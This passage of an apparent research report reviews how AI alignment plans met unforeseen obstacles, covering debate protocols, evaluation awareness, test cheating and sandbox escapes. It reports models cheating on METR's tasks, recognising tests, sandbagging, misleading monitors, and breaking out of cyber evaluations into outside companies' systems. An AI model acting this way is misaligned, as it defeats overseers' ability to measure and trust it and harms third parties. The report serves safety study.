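In the first row, changing the majority requires overturning a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favour. If that quarter is chosen at random, each supporting study has a 1/4 chance of changing and the conclusion is certain to change, so *ρ* is 4. In the last row, changing one randomly chosen step is enough to change the conclusion, and each step has only a 1/100 chance of changing.

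The main theorem has two parts. For a debate with *d* rounds of subclaims, an honest prover with a stable argument and correct answers to all its subclaims can expect a payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits its average payoff to

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*

where *η* is an error that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. A prover that answers only 80% of the questions correctly can therefore get little more than 80% of what an honest one could. This second part needs no stability, so a dishonest prover can't profit on average by making its argument unstable.

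These guarantees hold only on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong. They also require the prover to settle on a strategy first, and the right estimator depends on that strategy. The first version of the paper, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras submitted on 16 June 2025, had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and a July 2026 revision contains the definition given here.

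### Barnes's objection

Barnes admired the technical work but argued that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down recursively. She had never claimed that such arguments must fool a judge, who can always stay safe by refusing any argument that might be obfuscated. The problem in 2020 was telling obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that are equally long and fragile, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from that time.

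Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede most of this. They write that their protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable, so it rejects both. The protocol will therefore leave some questions unresolved even though both debaters know the answer. They defend the restriction by arguing that people should distrust any argument that combines many imprecise judgements and fails if one of them is slightly off. That is reasonable in politics or medicine, but a long mathematical proof is equally fragile and may still be sound. They suggest that debaters could give such proofs in a form that a computer can check.

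The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many important questions have stable arguments, which neither side has measured. Barnes still hoped for a protocol that accepts a fragile argument when the debaters can quickly tell which part would contain an error. For example, a mathematician can often see at once that a proposed lemma is false, but can't see which range contains a large number's factors.

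### What the repair added to the list

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Irving worked on the protocol, lists the remaining problems in *Computational Complexity Theory*. Ten are about debate protocols, and nearly all of those concern prover-estimator debate or arose from it. Five more are about whether pieces of evidence are independent.

The independence problems affect whether real arguments are stable. An argument can become stable by drawing on many separate pieces of evidence, but an AI may offer ten studies that seem separate and all rely on the same faulty data. Human judges also share biases, so adding more judges may not help. Even a well-supported argument usually has a fragile step. For example, a debater may have to clarify a vague question before presenting evidence, and a mistake in doing so ruins everything that follows. The theorems assume that everyone already knows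 such steps, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

The estimator also requires a lot of computation. The amount grows with *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round, because the estimator has to handle every combination of true and false. This factor is 1,536 for three subclaims and more than ten billion for ten. Nobody could run the general method on 100 subclaims at once, although the estimator in the example above can handle that many because its probabilities follow a simple pattern. The computation also grows with the square of 1/*η*, and *η* has to be small compared with a payoff that shrinks with every round. Finally, the proof shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it requires the true answers at every step, and finding them takes exponential computation.

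The new protocol also lost two features of earlier versions. In the 2018 version, each debater could answer the other's statements with counterarguments, and the 2020 team added cross-examination to stop debaters from shifting their meaning. The estimator only states probabilities, so it can neither make counterarguments nor cross-examine. Fixing one problem therefore removed the fix for an earlier one, and ambiguity may be a problem again. UK AISI asks whether someone can restore both features without letting obfuscation back in.

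### A limit on changing the rules

In October 2026, some of the same researchers solved several of these problems and showed why another is so hard to solve. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the first debater breaks the question into subclaims and says which are true. If the second debater shows that the argument is too fragile, meaning that its *ρ* exceeds an agreed limit, the first loses. Otherwise, the second picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

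Suppose the first debater falsely claims that most papers in a field support a conclusion, and puts the share at two thirds. At least a sixth of all the papers must then be mislabelled, so a random pick from the supposed supporters finds a mislabelled one at least a quarter of the time. After three such rounds, the chance that every pick was a false claim, including the one that reaches the judge, is at least 1 in 64. With 99 subclaims per round, there are about 970,000 claims at the bottom, so these odds are far better than those of a blind search among them.

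The second debater never has to know which subclaim is false or estimate any probabilities, so the estimator's exponential computation is no longer needed. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. However, the protocol still works only for the same stable arguments as before.

Li and colleagues also proved that new rules alone can't extend it. If every round of an argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, any method that is right with probability 1 − *δ* needs at least (1 − 2*δ*) × *ρ*^*d* human judgements. For the 100-step argument in which every step must be true, being right 90% of the time takes at least 80 judgements, and a judge who can make that many has little need for a debate. This largely confirms the 2020 suspicion that nobody can efficiently distinguish obfuscated arguments from fragile honest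 ones.

The proof treats human judgement as a black box, so the checker can only find out whether a subclaim is true by asking a person. Real debaters have knowledge of their own, so the proof does not rule out Barnes's hope for cases in which they can quickly find the faulty part. But a protocol would have to use that knowledge, and Li and colleagues leave open whether one can.

Other theorists have dropped the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a single prover whose work a checker can verify with little effort. According to Li and colleagues, this is possible if the result survives errors in a small share of the human judgements, which is again a form of stability, or if those judgements have a special algebraic structure. Human opinions seem unlikely to have such a structure.

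### Experiments in 2026

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, questions about long reading passages, and a stronger model in place of the human judge. They trained the estimator on the correct answers to the subclaims and the prover with reinforcement learning.

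The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% during training, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%, although it could read the passage. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and say the failure is not merely a matter of scale. Their results don't establish that, since they also list small models, shallow debates and unreliable rewards among the likely causes. They say the experiment doesn't refute the protocol, and they did not test for obfuscated arguments.

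Others report more success with debate in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit when the judge is weaker than the model it rewards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that, when an AI gives the scores, models trained with debate are less prone to earning high scores without doing the task properly. It leaves for future work tasks that can't be checked automatically, where supervisors would need debate most, and debaters who exploit a judge's weaknesses.

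Who judges a debate may matter as much as its rules. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for what judges believed beforehand to isolate the debate's effect, and finds that people improved their answers while weaker models did not. Many debate experiments have used language models as judges because they are cheap. If this result holds up, those experiments are a poor guide to how well debate would work with people, and researchers may have to return to slow, expensive human trials like those of 2020 to learn how often obfuscated arguments succeed.

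## Safety evaluations that first needed the tests themselves repaired

Debate and ELK are ways of training models that people can't easily check. Developers also run safety evaluations before releasing models, and the plan for these looks much simpler. They measure whether a model has dangerous abilities or misbehaves, then act on the result. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic had also committed to pausing training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control it, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

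Acting on a test result makes sense only if models behave in tests as they would in use, their scores reflect their abilities, and the tests do no harm. As models improved, testers found they could not assume any of this.

### Why a recognised test proves little

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the first anecdotal report to Claude 3 Opus in 2024. During a task, the model speculated that someone had inserted a prompt as a joke or to see whether it was paying attention. The paper also cites a 2025 report from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs in Apollo's tests for scheming.

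Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the tasks it takes to be real, but never in a task it recognises as a test. Testers give it 20 independent tasks. If it recognises none of them, it has only about a 1% chance of behaving well throughout, so a clean record is about 87 times as likely from a model that never misbehaves. If it recognises each test 90% of the time, it has a 67% chance of a clean record, and the same result is only 1.5 times as likely from a model that never misbehaves. The testers would then need about 220 tasks to get evidence as strong as in the first case, and if the model recognised every test, adding tasks would not help.

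Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because it may do something harmful after concluding that a simulation has no victims. On an ability test, a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. Testers therefore can't correct for test recognition by lowering every score.

There is evidence that recognising a test affects how a model behaves. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which a model's safety-relevant behaviour changed when researchers strengthened or removed the directions in its activations linked to recognising tests. Anthropic ran this kind of check on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

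### Measuring and reducing recognition

The easiest way to measure whether a model recognizes a test is to count how often its written reasoning mentions being tested. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness rose from 20% to 80% over its training. 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026) reports that Apollo found suspicion of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra, which became OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026, compared with 27.7% for its predecessor.

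These counts miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down. Models that answer without first reasoning in writing mention being tested less than 1% of the time, though they don't clearly act as if they were unaware of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. If later models follow this trend, a falling count could mean that they recognise fewer tests or just mention fewer of those they recognise.

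Counting how often a model suspects a test also doesn't show whether its suspicions are right. A model that suspects a test in every conversation would score 100% even if it couldn't tell tests from real use. Li and colleagues therefore include transcripts of real use. They ask a model up to five closed questions about whether each transcript comes from a test, and score the transcript by the share of answers that point to a test. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

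Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at distinguishing 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. The scores measure how well models make this distinction when asked directly, but not how often they make it unprompted or whether it changes their behavior.

Li and colleagues had to repair this measurement too. An earlier benchmark asked every model the same five questions, chosen for their performance on GPT-4.1, which understated some other models' AUROC by up to 0.08. The real transcripts caused another bias, because they came from people's conversations with several models. Every judge, whatever its own family, rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use, so a collection with many of them would make real use easier to distinguish from tests. About 11% of the variation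 in scores for real use came from which model had produced the transcript, when none should have, and this bias could change how the judges ranked.

The obvious way to make models less likely to recognize tests is to make the tests look more like ordinary work. In a Chinese evaluation of a DeepSeek model, described in 新智元's article, the rate of evaluation awareness was 77 to 95% in tests with an obvious safety conflict, and it fell to 25 to 67% when the testers presented the tasks as ordinary engineering or research. A related effort from March 2026, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, measures how easily a reader can tell automated audits from real use and whether giving the auditor real deployment resources makes this harder. Even the 25% rate in the DeepSeek evaluation is high, and a disguise that works on one model may not work on the next.

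### Three time horizons for one model

A model can also get a good score without doing the task. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

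METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

The rule for scoring cheating matters because it can determine whether a model's success rate on a group of tasks is above or below 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds on 30%, which suggests a horizon shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 80%, which suggests a longer one. If the testers discard the five cheating attempts, it succeeds on three of the remaining five, or 60%, but the testers lose half their data.

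METR scored Sol in all three ways:

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, since the model did not solve the task as set. But a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case the estimate of its ability is too low. The estimate could also be too high, because any cheating METR failed to detect still counts as success.

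Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding a hidden answer, which may take skill, but not the skill the task was designed to measure. The resulting estimate is also more than ten times as long as the longest tasks, so it depends almost entirely on extending the fitted curve beyond the data.

Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest. If it cheats mainly when stuck, the remaining tasks are the easier ones and the estimate is too high. In Sol's case, discarding also left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a horizon of this length. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

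METR did not consider any of the three figures from its own test a robust measurement, so it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. On that basis it judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, and it may well have been right.

METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because it meant OpenAI could probably detect worse tendencies too. METR added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

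### Tests that reached real systems

A safety evaluation can cause harm if the model is able to act outside the test environment. In July 2026, models in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls meant to isolate them and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the tasks they were given.

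Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The review missed some transcripts, and in August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026. A much wider search then found no others as severe. The office of U.S. Rep. Greg Casar of Texas objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

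Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and the models often treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In July the company said that the models had believed this, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

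These incidents complicate the remedy for evaluation awareness, which is to make tests realistic so that a model behaves as it does in ordinary use. If realistic tests are common, a model has more reason to treat a real system as part of a test. Anthropic has asked for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds to a test against its risks.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe either. Both companies later built simulations based on the incidents to see whether newer models would do better. In Anthropic's simulations, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two later models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the company's own simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra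 never did.

The newer models may be safer, but a model can recognise these tests too. Anthropic's later models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the company is cautious about applying the results to real systems. OpenAI wrote in a September update to its system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account.

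### What the repairs cost

As a result, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It resumed the internal ones after a brief pause and the external ones by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also paused some of its environments for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from scores on the tasks it attempts. OpenAI paused some training in the summer and again after a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

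| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations | Less than six weeks from 23 July |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |

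Some of these pauses overlapped, so adding their durations would overstate the delay. The company had another reason to slow down in August, because it had evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. But at least some of the paused work was on the critical path. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says securing its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

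The pauses delayed safety work as well as new models. Anthropic's outside partners could not run cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and OpenAI had to move its workloads to more secure environments before resuming them, starting with safety and alignment research. Monitoring is also a permanent addition, and OpenAI estimates that it increases the inference compute (the computing used to run a model) of the monitored work by about 20%.

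The repairs were still incomplete in the autumn. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, announced several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

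Anthropic argued in a November paper that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in longer conversations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Sources told Axios that some unreleased models gave misleading explanations meant to satisfy human monitors, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. The quoted sources were unnamed, so outsiders can't easily check their accounts.

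### Foresight or scheduling

One objection is that researchers had long predicted evaluation awareness and cheating, so the companies knew what they had to do and started too late. The record partly supports this. A 2024 dataset already tested whether models could tell evaluations from deployment, and Anthropic has been building tools to catch cheating in training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it was testing in early 2025. Both problems were therefore known but underestimated, and the question is whether an earlier start would have solved them.

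Anthropic started addressing cheating early but still fell behind. By spring 2026 it was producing new RL environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems such as cheating and broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. More reviewers or fewer environments would probably have helped, so scheduling explains a good part of this failure.

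The objection applies less well to isolation. Sealing off a test environment is ordinary security work, and Anthropic's new rules, such as checking before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, needed no scientific advance. Anthropic also had people to do this work. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but it admits that their work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. In September, *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quoted OpenAI as saying, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Both companies had assumed that isolation was already in place, a failure of foresight even though much of the remedy was routine.

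Evaluation awareness is harder to blame on a late start, because nobody yet knows how to remove it. Anthropic says that building alignment tests that represent how a model behaves in use is an open research problem. If researchers had begun making tests more realistic in 2024, they would probably have better methods now. But they could not have checked whether a test was realistic enough by using models too weak to recognize it as a test, and they would have had to check again with every new model.

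## What the cases share and where they differ

In the table below, the plan date is the date of the document that set out the next steps. An obstacle counts as stated once researchers publicly described it as something they had to overcome, and the first partial answer is the first published result that removed or explained part of it. Intervals are approximate where the record gives only a year or an upper limit.

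| Case | Plan | Obstacle stated | First partial answer | Months, plan to statement | Months, statement to answer | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | March 2020 | June 2022 | October 2023 | 27 | 16 | SAEs run on the largest models but don't reliably find a model's own directions |
| Residual error | October 2023 | June 2024 | Second half of 2024 | 8 | 1 to 6 | Partly explained, not removed |
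| Wrong features | October 2023 | May 2024 | 2025 | 7 | 8 to 19 | Several standard tests are unreliable |
| Circuits | March 2020 | March 2025 | July 2025 | 60 | 4 | Partial methods, no independent audit |
| ELK | December 2021 | 2022 | November 2025 | 1 to 12 | 35 to 46 | Progress mostly on untrained networks |
| Debate | 2018 | December 2020 | June 2025 | 24 to 35 | 54 | Proofs for stable arguments only |
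| Evaluations | September 2023 | 2024 | By December 2025 | 4 to 15 | 23 at most | Models still recognise tests |

Some of these dates depend on a judgement about what counts as the plan, the obstacle or the answer. For both residual error and wrong features, the plan dates from Anthropic's statement in October 2023 that engineering was the next main obstacle. For ELK, the need for a theory of explanation counts as the obstacle, and ARC's set of estimators for networks with random weights counts as the answer. For evaluations, the experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests counts as the answer.

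The interval from plan to statement mostly reflects when researchers reached the step. It is 60 months for circuits because nobody could trace connections between a language model's features before finding the features themselves. The interval from statement to answer is a better guide to difficulty. All four interpretability obstacles had a partial answer within 19 months, while ELK took at least 35 and debate took 54. Interpretability researchers can try an idea on an existing model, whereas the debate researchers needed a proof. But some answers were also smaller achievements than others. Splitting the residual error into two parts, for example, was a smaller achievement than a new debate protocol.

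The length of the debate interval depends heavily on what counts as an answer. The 2023 protocol avoided obfuscated arguments by requiring debaters to write everything out, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a significant sacrifice. Counting that protocol would shorten the interval to between 25 and 36 months, while counting only the corrected theorem of July 2026 would lengthen it to 67 months.

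### Three ways of sorting the cases

| Case | How researchers found the obstacle | Named beforehand? | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Experiment | Yes | Added a step |
| Residual error | Larger scale | Yes | Added a step |
| Wrong features | Experiment | Yes, as routine checking | Added a step |
| Circuits (interference weights) | Theory | Not in the plan | Replaced a method |
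| ELK | Theory | Only as one possible direction | Replaced a method |
| Debate | Experiment | Yes, as an assumption | Replaced a method |
| Evaluations | Larger scale | Mostly | Added a step |

In five of the seven cases, researchers had already identified the obstacle but underestimated how much depended on it. Taking the known difficulty more seriously would have helped more than better foresight. Even in evaluations, where both companies wrongly assumed that their test environments were isolated, researchers already knew about cheating and test recognition.

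The plans had largely left out two obstacles, the same two that researchers found through theory. This may be because an experimenter runs into a difficulty early, as a strange neuron or an error that won't go to zero, and has to name it. ARC's researchers, by contrast, could hardly ask how to find explanations before they had decided they needed them. But two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and in the debate case the assumption came from theory while experiments showed that people could exploit it.

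No single obstacle made a group abandon its goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its goal after running into several obstacles, and debate researchers narrowed theirs to cover only arguments that survive small errors.

In every case, a repair led to another requirement. Some repairs create the new problem. Reconstruction error exists only because researchers use SAEs or transcoders, and prover-estimator debate lost cross-examination because of its design. Other repairs only uncover a problem that was already there. If a network stores features in superposition, its weights contain interference whether or not anyone has found the features. The difference matters for planning because researchers can sometimes avoid the first kind of problem by choosing a different repair. For example, tracing circuits through neurons introduces no reconstruction error.

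Repairs can also shorten the list of subproblems. The debate protocol of October 2026 removed the need for an estimator, and ARC appears to have dropped capacity allocation after changing its theory. Research also normally raises new questions, so any agenda that people are still working on will seem to confirm that each repair exposes another requirement.

### Expected obstacles that proved easy

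Some problems that researchers feared turned out to be easy. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) recall in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that, after the one-layer study of October 2023, a major concern was whether SAEs would work on large models, since the engineering might have been impractical or large models might have worked differently. The team published its results for Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 May 2024, seven and a half months after the one-layer study.

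The team treated this as an ordinary machine learning problem. They trained SAEs with different amounts of computation, found that the loss fell roughly as a power law, and used the trend to decide how long to train the largest one. Some of its latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAE had trained only on text. Gao and colleagues reported SAEs for GPT-4 the following month, so the success was not limited to one company's model.

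Templeton and colleagues also chose a convenient part of the model to study. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, at the middle of the model. It has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute, but the blocker that Anthropic's researchers had described in 2022 was the MLP layers. The largest dictionary was also less efficient. It was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents, because so many had died. The method proved easy to run at scale, but that doesn't settle how good the recovered features are.

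#### Did specifying human values get easier?

People disagree about whether language models removed another expected obstacle. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long argued that alignment is very difficult, had warned that people could not write down everything they want. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device that produces whatever outcome its user specifies. The user asks it to get his mother as far as possible from the centre of a burning building. The building explodes and throws her into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

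Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 had shown part of this problem to be easier than MIRI expected. His argument depends on separating three things:

1. The model understands what people value.
2. People can use the model to judge whether an outcome is good.
3. The model cares about those values itself.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never doubted the first and that GPT-4 did not settle the third. His claim was about the second. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said. He expected people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as a person's.

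To show that MIRI had expected this to be hard, Barnett quoted a 2016 paper by its researcher Nate Soares: "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." He also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares called a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia* a fairly realistic picture of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room.

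Soares, of MIRI, had written that most of the alignment problem was getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. In May 2024 Yudkowsky replied in a note added to his essay, denying that he or MIRI had ever expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values. He said the essay was about how complex those values are, and therefore how much someone has to get an AI to want. Barnett had not accused MIRI of the view Yudkowsky denied, so this part of the reply misses his argument. Yudkowsky's stronger objection is that a function that judges outcomes has to exist physically, perhaps as a person pressing a button, and an AI rewarded through the button may learn to seize it.

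Another MIRI researcher, Rob Bensinger, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and that this changed some of their models. Barnett suspects this mistaken expectation explains the disagreement. If MIRI's researchers thought machines would master language only just before AGI, they would have expected that ability to come too late to help specify values.

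The written record supports Barnett on the narrow point. MIRI's technical agenda called writing out people's full intentions implausible, if not impossible, and proposed that a system learn them from data. It also required that the system be built to pursue what it had learned. Language models made the learning much easier, but they did not remove the need to build the system to pursue those intentions. METR found cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that a model in 2026 may still pursue a score in ways its testers plainly did not intend.

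#### Choosing better latents

Steering with SAEs may be a smaller example. Shi and colleagues report that on the AxBench benchmark, which scores steering from 0 to 2, SAE latents averaged 0.165 and prompting averaged 0.894. In 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the benchmark's automatic labels with supervised labelling and selection of latents. SAE steering then came close to a standard fine-tuning method, although prompting still did better. Part of the weak result therefore came from how people chose latents, rather than from the dictionaries themselves. The remedy needs supervision, which SAEs were meant to reduce.

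Researchers got past these obstacles with more computation, language models that companies had built for other reasons, or better use of an existing tool. But planners can't reliably use this to recognise an easy step in advance, because in late 2023 residual error also looked like something more computation would fix.

Passing a step easily can expose the next problem, just as a difficult repair can, which weakens the idea that a new requirement is a sign of trouble. Templeton and colleagues succeeded in scaling SAEs, and Gao and colleagues could measure the floor in the reconstruction error only because they had trained very large SAEs themselves.

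### What seven cases cannot show

All seven cases are in this report because researchers ran into trouble. Steps that went as planned seldom get a paper of their own, so the record would look much the same whether seven steps out of 10 had run into trouble or seven out of 100. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how common unanticipated subproblems are.

The fifty questions that Shi and colleagues reviewed are a partial check, because researchers wrote them down before knowing the answers. In 2022, researchers requested a toy model that they could solve exactly, and they got a positive answer that year for a simplified version. The list has the opposite bias, because people who write down open problems tend to leave out those they expect to be easy.

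One of the three questions that need restating is how many features a model has. The answer may depend on whether this means features the model can represent, features one decoder can read at the same time, or features the network can compute, so someone has to choose a definition before counting. The three questions that need restating resemble unanticipated subproblems, and the list wasn't selected to include them. They make up 6% of the list, but they are questions rather than steps in a plan, so this figure is not an estimate of how often plans are incomplete.

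The comparison also gives interpretability too much weight. Its four cases are not independent evidence, because they belong to one line of research with many of the same people, and researchers noticed each obstacle partly through work on an earlier one. If the four were counted as one, only four cases would remain in total, and added steps would no longer outnumber replaced methods. The speed of the interpretability answers would also describe only one field, and perhaps mostly one company.

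Few agendas included a schedule, so most of the plan dates come from papers that described a direction but set no deadline. Researchers also tend to wait until they have something to say about an obstacle before publishing it, which makes the time between finding an obstacle and first answering it look shorter than it was. Anthropic's team, for example, had worried about interference weights for years before describing them in print.

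Calendar months also don't account for how many people were working. The debate protocol took about seven times as many months as scaling SAEs, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* has 26 authors, while the first version of the prover-estimator paper had three. If all of them had worked full time for the whole interval, which they certainly did not, scaling SAEs would have taken 195 person-months and the debate protocol 162.

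## How to budget for steps that are not yet known

Planners have to ask for a definite amount of time and money even when they can't tell how common missing steps are. Planners in other fields have developed several ways to do this, and alignment researchers have tried a few of them.

### Multiply the estimate

The simplest method is to multiply the estimate by a fixed factor. In *The Plan*, Wentworth allowed at least 1.5 to 2 times as long as he expected to need for a fallback solution, to cover the planning fallacy, a safety margin and time to iterate. By that rule, for example, a team with 10 months of listed work would ask for 15 to 20. The team wouldn't have to say what the extra time was for, so it could be used for a missing step, a slow one or an illness.

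Multiplying every estimate by the same factor treats routine and exploratory work alike. Suppose one team wants to run an existing test on a new model, and another wants to define "explanation" precisely enough for an algorithm to use. If both estimate 12 months, a factor of 2 gives both 24 months. The team running the test probably needs much less than that, and the team working on the definition may need several times more.

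Wentworth's later updates show how hard it is to judge whether a factor was large enough. In *The Plan 2022 Update* he revealed that he had privately estimated about 8 years for the whole plan, roughly 3 for the core concepts of agency and 5 for making the theory work in practice. In 2021 he had publicly claimed only a better than even chance of success before AGI, which he expected in 10 to 15 years. The plan could therefore take about 1.3 to 1.9 times as long as he estimated and still finish before AGI. After the first year he thought he was on schedule, with 7 years to go. But he had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in simulated environments by the middle of 2022, and this "basically didn't happen". He had spent much of the year attending conferences and workshops and training other researchers. A multiplier is a good way to allow for interruptions like these,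 which no list of research steps would include.

By the end of 2024, John Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on its main questions and tools, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. Four years into the plan, he still didn't know what the next important piece of the theory would look like. *The Plan − 2025 Update* also lists new bottlenecks, such as working out a system's high-level laws from its low-level details. One commenter saw little progress given how close Wentworth believed he was. The updates aren't a clean test of the 8-year estimate, because he had expected theory and practice to overlap and had broadened his goal in 2022, and they don't yet show what the right multiplier would have been.

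### Compare with finished projects

Planners can replace their own factor with a reference class, which is a record of how similar projects turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named the planning fallacy, recommended this kind of comparison, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned it into a procedure. The planner collects finished projects of the same kind, calculates how far each one overran, and finds the allowance that would have been enough for a chosen share of them.

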